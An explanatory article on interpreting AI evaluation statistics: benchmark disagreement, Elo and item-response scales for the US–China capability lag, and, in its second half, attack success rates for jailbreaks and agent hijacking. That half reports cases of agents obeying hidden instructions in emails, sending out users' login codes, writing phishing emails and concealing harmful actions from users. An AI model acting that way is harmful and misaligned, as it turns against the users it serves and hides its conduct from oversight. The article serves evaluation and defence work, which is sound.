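SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in existing software. PortBench, which CAISI created and keeps private, tests whether it can rewrite a program in another programming language. The score differences on the two benchmarks are both more than two and a half standard errors, even without pairing, but they point in opposite directions. A buyer who took either benchmark as a measure of software engineering in general would be confident in a choice that might be wrong, and a longer version of the same benchmark would only increase that confidence.

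Sampling intervals do leave out this kind of doubt. Keller and colleagues, in their blog post for CAISI, treat construct validity, whether a test measures the intended concept, as a separate question from uncertainty. But removing the interval would not make the test more valid, and the small standard errors showed that the reversal was unlikely to be chance. With standard errors of 10 points, the two benchmarks would have seemed compatible.

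An evaluator can therefore keep the interval and narrow the claim, for example to "fixes reported problems in SWE-bench Verified under these conditions". A claim about software engineering in general needs results from several different benchmarks, and its uncertainty budget needs to include the disagreement between them. Two benchmarks are far too few to estimate that disagreement well, but a gap that changes from 6 points in one direction to 17 in the other suggests the disagreement is much larger than any term in the invented budget.

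## How far Chinese models trail American ones in percent, odds and months

In spring 2026, two American institutions gave seemingly incompatible estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put the gap at 2.7% and described it as "effectively closed". In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind American models.

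Stanford HAI compared the top American and Chinese models in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote for the better of two answers. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and others on nine benchmarks with graded answers. Only Opus 4.6 appears in both comparisons. The different models and tests account for some of the disagreement between the results, but much of it comes from the units.

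### Where the 2.7% comes from

Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 had 1,464. The percentage matches the difference divided by the lower rating:

(1,503 − 1,464) / 1,464 = 2.7%

Dividing by the higher rating would give 2.6%. Stanford HAI seems to have used both divisors in another comparison, between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. That gap is 3.4% in the text (49 / 1,454) and 3.3% in the chapter's highlights (49 / 1,503).

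The percentage gap between two Arena ratings depends much less on the choice of denominator than on where the scale puts zero. Arena ratings form an interval scale, so if Arena lowered every rating by 1,000, its predictions would stay the same but the percentages would change.

| Comparison on Arena | Ratings | Gap in points | Gap in percent | After lowering all ratings by 1,000 | Predicted win rate of the leader |
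|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, February 2025 | 1,405 and 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Closed and open-weight, March 2026 | 1,503 and 1,454 | 49 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 57.0% |
| Closed and open-weight, May 2023 | 1,322 and 1,148 | 174 | 15.2% | 118% | 73.1% |

Stanford HAI also notes that the percentage gap between the two countries stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. With a leader at 1,503, the gap would have to reach 137 points to be 10%, and voters would then prefer the leader 69% of the time.

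### How an Elo rating works

The win rates in the table come from the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Stanford HAI calls Arena's ratings "Elo-like" without giving a formula, so the calculation here assumes the usual chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If *d* is the difference between two ratings, then

odds that the leader wins = 10^(*d* / 400)

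A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^0.0975, or 1.25 to 1. This equals a win rate of 1.25/2.25, or 55.6%, counting a draw as half a win.

In chess, ratings change after every game. A player gains *K* × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and *K* sets how far ratings move. With *K* = 32, Opus 4.6 would gain 14 points for beating Dola-Seed-2.0 and lose 18 for losing to it. A site that already has millions of votes can instead find the ratings that best fit all of them. Both methods use only differences between ratings, so whoever runs the ranking has to pick a reference point. For example, Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that published *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), sets human performance at 1,000 on one of its Elo scales.

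A win rate of 55.6% means voters prefer the American model about five times in nine. For someone who wants a chatbot for everyday questions, it is fair to call that gap "effectively closed". But the gap grew from 5 rating points to 39 between February 2025 and March 2026.

Voters also choose the answer they like, which may depend on its tone as well as its accuracy. If both models answer a question well, the vote is close to a coin toss, so a site with many easy questions will show small gaps. Stanford HAI itself cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test variants of a model privately and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

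### CAISI's scale

CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose capability (*θ*) equals the task's difficulty (*δ*) succeeds half the time. If its capability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. Nobody can observe *θ* or *δ* directly, so CAISI estimates them from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because the estimates account for how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

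The formula has the same form as Elo's, with a task in place of the opponent. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. It then reports capability on an Elo-like scale.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Odds of solving a task, relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro |
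|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which is an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or 14.1. In May, CAISI described the scale as a threefold increase in odds for every 200 points, which would give 12.5. The exact factor for 200 points is √10, or about 3.16. CAISI's later reports use a clearer description, a tenfold increase for every 400 points.

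The effect of 14 to 1 odds on the success rate depends on how hard the task is, so these odds do not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | Predicted chance for GPT-5.5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Under the fitted model, the ratio also means that if both models try many tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 14 that DeepSeek fails for every one that DeepSeek solves and GPT-5.5 fails.

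If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the 460-point difference is about ±40, since √(28² + 28²) is 39.6. That corresponds to odds between 11 and 18 to 1. The interval is lopsided around the central estimate of 14 to 1 because each added point multiplies the odds by the same factor.

### Where the gap is wide and where it vanishes

A single score assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage is the same on every task. CAISI's results for the nine benchmarks show that it is not.

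| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
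| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 | undefined |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |

None of the odds ratios that can be calculated is close to 14. Part of the reason is that averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. Suppose DeepSeek solves 90% of the easier half of a benchmark and 10% of the harder half. If GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times higher on every task, it would solve 99% and 61%. The averages would be 50% and 80%, an odds ratio of only 4. This could account for the first three rows. It is a much less convincing explanation for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, because nearly every task would have to be either trivial or practically impossible for both models.

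Odds ratios are also sensitive to rounding when scores are near 100%. CAISI later reported the SMT scores to one decimal place, as 98.7% and 95.7%, which lowers the ratio from 4.1 to 3.4.

The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of tests. DeepSeek trails by an average of 14 percentage points across the nine benchmarks. The average rises to 20 percentage points if each domain counts equally, as in CAISI's weighting, because cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the table and mathematics has three. Without the three benchmarks at the top of the table, the average gap is 4 percentage points. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, yet it is 199 points behind overall.

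Outsiders cannot rerun two of the three tests with the widest gaps, because PortBench is private and the ARC Prize Foundation has not published the set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. CAISI says it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. This matters because a sceptic might suspect a US government agency of choosing tests that make American models look good.

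Fixing the suite in advance deals with cherry-picking after the fact, but the suite can still lean towards skills in which American models happen to lead. Private tests also have a good justification, because a model cannot have seen the answers in training. CTF-Archive-Diamond has the widest gap, and CAISI describes it as public, which complicates the sceptic's case. However, DeepSeek's 32% on it is weaker evidence than the other scores, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

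### From points to months

The simpler of two common ways to turn a score into a lag is to find an earlier American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, so the choice of tests changes the lag by about six months.

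The other method fits a straight line to the scores of the leading American models over time:

lag = (height of the American line when the Chinese model came out − Chinese model's score) / slope of the American line

CAISI's scores and the release dates give an estimate of the slope. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 would score about 800, as CAISI's match implies, the American frontier rose 460 points in that time, or 54 a month. But the pace varied widely. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and was 199 points higher, a rise of 33 a month. The remaining 261 points took two and a half months, or about 100 a month. A gap of 199 points therefore equals six months at the slower pace and two at the faster one.

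Matching avoids this problem, but its lag estimates are coarse because a lag can only end on a day when someone released a model.

The gap in months also depends on which country's trend line is used. The American line shows how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's current level. Estimating when Chinese developers will reach GPT-5.5's level requires the slope of the Chinese line. If their models gained 40 points a month, closing a gap of 460 points would take eleven and a half months, and at 70 points a month it would take about six and a half.

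CAISI gives no interval for its eight-month lag. The score's uncertainty of 28 points adds little, because it equals only half a month at the average pace. The slope probably adds more. The lag is the gap divided by the slope, so their relative uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The gap of 460 ± 40 points is uncertain by about 9%. If the slope were uncertain by 20%, an invented figure, the lag would be uncertain by 22%, giving 8.5 ± 1.9 months.

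In its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI draws its trend lines using only models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. It shades the range of straight lines that the data do not rule out at the 95% level. This shading assumes that progress follows a straight line, and it does not show how far a single model may lie from the trend. In Epoch AI's analysis of cyber benchmarks, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a Chinese model exactly on that line would still have been about seven months behind Mythos.

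### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

The index has an arbitrary zero, as Arena's ratings do, and its unit seems to be arbitrary too. In the December data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no intervals, which suggests that these two models fix the scale as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. The Elo formula therefore cannot convert a gap of 8 points into odds.

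Points from different editions of the index are not interchangeable either. When Epoch AI first compared open-weight models with closed ones, it estimated the average gap at about 7 points and said this was similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the later December data, those two models were only 3.2 points apart.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated that comparison for Epoch. They found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points since January 2026, and compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a reader who converted the points into time at that pace would get about twice the reported lag. Chinese developers made many of the leading open-weight models, but the estimate leaves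 out closed Chinese models, so it doesn't strictly measure China's lag.

Epoch AI's intervals for individual models make the gaps between models look less certain than they are. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8) and China's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 (148.4 to 159.3). The intervals overlap, but both extend about 3 points below the score and 8 above it. Most of the uncertainty is probably shared, as it is when two models take the same test, so it largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the average gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

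### Later estimates

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That lag is two months shorter than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but this doesn't show that China has caught up by two months, because the two lags come from different scales. The 15 benchmarks in the July report do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed by 33 points.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on cyber skills alone. It used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The table below shows these results beside CAISI's and DeepSeek's.

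| Chinese model | Tests | About level with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US tests in five domains | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | US cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | US tests in several domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
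| GLM-5.2 | UK simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The two governments' cyber results for GLM-5.2 agree well, which is reassuring because they used different tasks. The longer lag on simulated networks may mean that the model struggles to carry out long plans, but UK AISI treats this lag as weaker evidence because there are few networks. On the same networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of cyber skills, so matching gives no exact lag. In 2025, UK AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

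UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together a week after its release in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's overall cyber score has a wider interval than the others because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Earlier that month, CAISI had reported 21.4 ± 0.9 for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so GLM-5.2's score differed between the two reports by about a third of the apparent gap between the two Chinese models.

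By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it six to seven months behind closed models.

News reports still give the gap both as a percentage and in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, and in November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a lag of up to nine months. These figures could all be accurate. A percentage also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 gives only about 6% more correct answers than DeepSeek V4 Pro (95.5% against 90.4%), but DeepSeek gives about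 twice as many wrong ones.

### Matching the measure to the question

A percentage of an Elo rating doesn't help with policy questions, because its size depends on where the scale starts. An official who wants to know whether people will switch to Chinese chatbots should look at the win rate and the price. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, and was cheaper on five of seven. The two extremes differ more as ratios than the percentages suggest, since GPT-5.4 mini cost 2.1 times as much as DeepSeek at one extreme and DeepSeek cost 1.4 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini at the other.

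A company that wants to automate a particular kind of work will find the success rate on that work more useful than any overall score. The choice of model would hardly matter for competition mathematics, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 34 points lower than GPT-5.5 on porting software between languages.

Months suit questions about time, such as how long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes available to everyone. UK AISI uses its lag this way. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use, so the lag is roughly the time organisations have to fix their systems with the help of the best closed models. For this purpose the lag should come from cyber tests of open-weight models, because an average over mathematics and science could be wrong by months. Using the lag this way is also a forecast, and the institute warns that its results do not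 predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Supporters of export controls want to know how much larger the gap is than it would have been without them, and none of these measures can answer that alone. An analyst can at least see whether the gap is growing by tracking the difference in points, or the odds, on one version of one scale with the same benchmarks throughout. Published lags mainly cover released models, and American companies may have stronger ones they haven't released, as Tech Jack Solutions notes in its summary of Epoch's work.

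A model's distance from the frontier may not matter at all if the concern is how people could misuse it. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

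## Comparing how often attacks on models succeed

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were still "12 times more likely" on average to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

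The two findings concern different attacks. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and disguises a request so that the model answers it instead of refusing as it normally would. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another model.

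### A ratio without its rates

NIST's summary does not give the two rates behind the ratio of 12. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* repeated only the ratio, and quoted a congressman who hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

Readers can infer little about the rates from the ratio. No rate can exceed 100%, so the American average was at most 8.3%. Rates of 96% and 8% would fit the ratio, but so would 12% and 1%, or 1.2% and 0.1%. In 1,000 attacks, the less secure model would be hijacked 880 more times than the American average with the first pair of rates, and 11 more times with the last.

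Press reports give rates for single tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older DeepSeek R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models, a gap of 33 percentage points and a ratio of about 9. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so the ratio is undefined. Neither result involves R1-0528, but they suggest that some of the gaps were large in absolute terms.

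"On average" is ambiguous too. Suppose two models fail on 40% and 20% of attempts at one task, and on 22% and 1% at another. The ratios are 2 and 22, which average 12. But the average failure rates are 31% and 10.5%, and their ratio is about 3. Averaging the ratios gives the most weight to the task on which the safer model fails least often. Averaging the rates first avoids this, and also allows the comparison to include tasks on which the safer model never fails.

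### Ninety-four percent against eight

The jailbreaking rates are public, so anyone can restate them.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 94 − 8 | 86 points | 85 to 87 |
| Risk ratio | 94 / 8 | 11.75 | 11.0 to 12.6 |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 92 / 6 | 15.3 | 14.1 to 16.8 |
| Odds ratio | (94/6) / (8/92) | 180 | 155 to 212 |

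To a regulator who worries about misuse, the 86-point difference means that DeepSeek's model responds to 86 more of every 100 malicious requests that use this technique. The risk ratio implies that about 91% of the successful jailbreaks would disappear if all users of DeepSeek's model switched to an American one. But jailbreakers choose their own model, and anyone can download DeepSeek's. As long as it remains available, the highest rate among capable models matters more to a regulator than the ratio between two of them.

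Hijacking is different because the victim chooses the model. A company that moves its email agent to a model with a twelfth of the hijacking rate can expect a twelfth as many successful attacks, if attackers don't change their methods. It needs the actual rates as well as their ratio to decide whether that reduction justifies the cost of switching.

The odds ratio of 180 is mainly useful inside a statistical model, such as the one behind CAISI's capability scores, where it would correspond to a gap of about 900 points. Users and regulators can learn little from it, and it is more sensitive to rounding than any other figure in the table.

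### When the safer model almost never fails

Suppose an evaluator attacks two models 200 times each, and the less secure one fails 24 times, or 12%. A few failures by the other model greatly change the ratio of the two failure rates, which is 24 if that model fails once but 8 if it fails three times.

| Failures of the safer model | Rate | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | 2% | 10 points | 6 |
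| 2 of 200 | 1% | 11 points | 12 |
| 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 11.5 points | 24 |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 12 points | undefined |

Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a risk ratio on a logarithmic scale. If the models fail *a* times in *n*₁ attempts and *b* times in *n*₂, then approximately

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

With 24 and 2 failures, the standard error is 0.73, and the ratio is 12, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 50. The interval for the difference is much more informative, at 6 to 16 points. Nearly all of the ratio's uncertainty comes from the term 1/*b*, so the evaluator should run any extra attempts on the safer model. If that model failed 20 times in 2,000 attempts, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 6.8 and 21.

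*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often two DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests. When asked directly, V3.2-Speciale complied with 11.67% of requests and the ordinary V3.2 with 0.33%, a ratio of 35. Under jailbreaks, the rates were 45.33% and 9.60%, a ratio of 4.7. Jailbreaks therefore narrowed the gap between the models when measured as a ratio, but widened it from 11 to 36 percentage points when measured as a difference.

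The ratio of 35 also appears to depend on a single response. The results without jailbreaks come in steps of 2% across six categories, which suggests 50 requests per category and 300 in total, so 0.33% is one response. A second failure would have halved the ratio to 17.5. Treating the responses as independent gives a rough interval of 5 to 250 for this ratio. With jailbreaks, there seem to be 1,500 responses per model, and the interval is 4.0 to 5.6.

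When no attack on the safer model succeeds, the number of attempts limits how large a difference the comparison can support. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. If none of 100 independent attempts on Claude succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and the lowest rate for GLM-5.3 would be at least 21 times as high. If there were only 20 attempts, the same calculation would support a ratio of only about 4.

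Some analysts avoid dividing by zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each model's results. If one model fails in 24 of 200 attempts and another in 0 of 200, this gives a ratio of 49. With 240 and 0 failures in 2,000 attempts each, the ratio is 481, although the observed failure rates are still 12% and 0%. A lower limit on the ratio, reported with the number of attempts, is easier to interpret.

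### Halving a rare failure

An improvement can also sound large because the earlier success rate was low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. The attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with these results could truthfully advertise a 50% reduction in the attack success rate.

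In absolute terms, the reduction is half a percentage point, or five fewer successes per 1,000 attempts. A small firm whose agent faces 20 such attacks a year would avoid one successful attack per decade, while an email service that faces a million would avoid 5,000 a year. The proportional reduction is the same for both, so each needs its own number of attacks and cost per successful attack to work out what the better model is worth.

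These rates also don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

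1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For models with success rates of 1% and 3%, this gives the following.

| Attempts | Safer model | Less safe model | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.2% | 32 | 1.5 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.7 | 1.01 | about 27,000 |

The models are the same in every row, but as the number of attempts grows, the risk ratio falls towards 1 and the odds ratio rises sharply. The difference in percentage points peaks at 39 at about 54 attempts, then shrinks. "Three times as safe" is therefore true of a single attempt but nearly meaningless against someone who can make 500. The average number of attempts needed for a first success, 100 for one model and 33 for the other, does not depend on *k*. This measure suits a defender who can limit attempts or make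 each one expensive.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate for 25 would have been practically 100%. Some combinations of task and attack must almost never work, even when repeated. For example, the average would also be 80% if four tasks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did.

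The competition shows the same pattern. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, which would be about 324 for each of the 37 malicious behaviours if competitors had spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have elicited about 30 of the 37 behaviours at least once. They elicited only 13, so the successes were concentrated in certain behaviours. Attacks succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any of the other 12 models, but how much more vulnerable it was than Opus depends on the measure.

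| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% | 8 | 17 |
| Behaviours triggered at least once | 35% | 100% | 65 | 2.8 |
| Successes of attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% | 42.5 | 18 |

The second row slightly favours Opus, because competitors made about 60% more attempts against Gemini. It is still the most relevant row for a company that cannot tolerate even one successful attack. The first row suits a company that wants to estimate its losses from a known number of attacks, and the third reflects attackers who reuse attacks that others have found.

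Changing an attack can raise its success rate more than repeating it. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute designed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on a separate set of tasks rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The model had looked secure mainly because it already resisted the older attacks.

An average also counts every success equally. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. A model that blocked only the harmless email would get the same average as one that blocked only the ransom, if the other rates matched. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

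### What counts as an attempt or a success

Competitors could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. If they had divided by the 67,634 submissions, the rate would have been 12.8%.

An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus concealed the action in about 24% of cases, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. If harmful actions that the agent didn't conceal also count, Gemini's rate is about 8 times that of Opus instead of 17. A bank would probably count them if the action was transferring money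 to a thief, but concealment matters more for an attack that continues unnoticed for months.

Partial successes cause a similar problem. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two judges to score the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The judges counted similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772) but very different numbers of partial successes (298 and 1,060). With partial successes included, the totals are 1,117 and 1,832, so changing the judge alone increases the measured success rate by 64%.

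### Conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. They start from the estimand, the quantity that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. In jailbreaking, it is a probability that depends on four choices:

- what counts as undesirable behaviour
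- which harmful goals attackers are likely to have
- what resources and information the attackers have
- how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per goal

The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a good estimate of its own estimand. A narrow confidence interval is not evidence that either condition is met.

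Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of two jailbreaking methods compared success rates that measured different things. The study reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the settings with which a model picks its words, and 31% for one that adds text to the request. The first method generated 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the second generated one. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

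To separate the effects of the settings and repetition, the researchers sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, using two of Meta's Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, even where the single-response rate was flat.

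An example shows how both can be true. If a model at a low temperature always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, its single-response rate is 20%, and repeating the requests doesn't raise the share that succeed. If a higher temperature gave every request a 20% chance, the single-response rate would still be 20%, but nearly all 100 requests would succeed within 49 attempts. In the experiment, higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more, and small chances add up quickly over 49 attempts.

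In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a new method that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 repetitions of the unmodified request to count as effective.

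### Requests and judges that distort the rate

Measurement validity can fail when requests are not harmful, because a model that helpfully answers a harmless question then counts as unsafe. The same earlier study presented its ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

Judges also make mistakes. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

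measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of responses from each correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% for the first model but 76% and 16% for the second. A judge can therefore distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both models, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and attack method.

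For rare failures, false positives do the most damage. Take true rates of 8.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of 17, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 1%. The measured rates would be 8.6% and 1.4%, and the ratio would fall to about 6. Most of the safer model's apparent failures would be the judge's own mistakes. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for *α*:

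*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When the attack success rate is near zero, the correction needs a very precise estimate of the judge's false positive rate. Having people check every apparent success against the safer model is usually simpler, since there are few of them. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the successes that the judge missed.

A single successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, however many other attempts failed, so not every test needs to report a success rate. The first finding in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is that competitors hijacked each of the 13 models at least once.

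### No successful attacks on GLM-5.2

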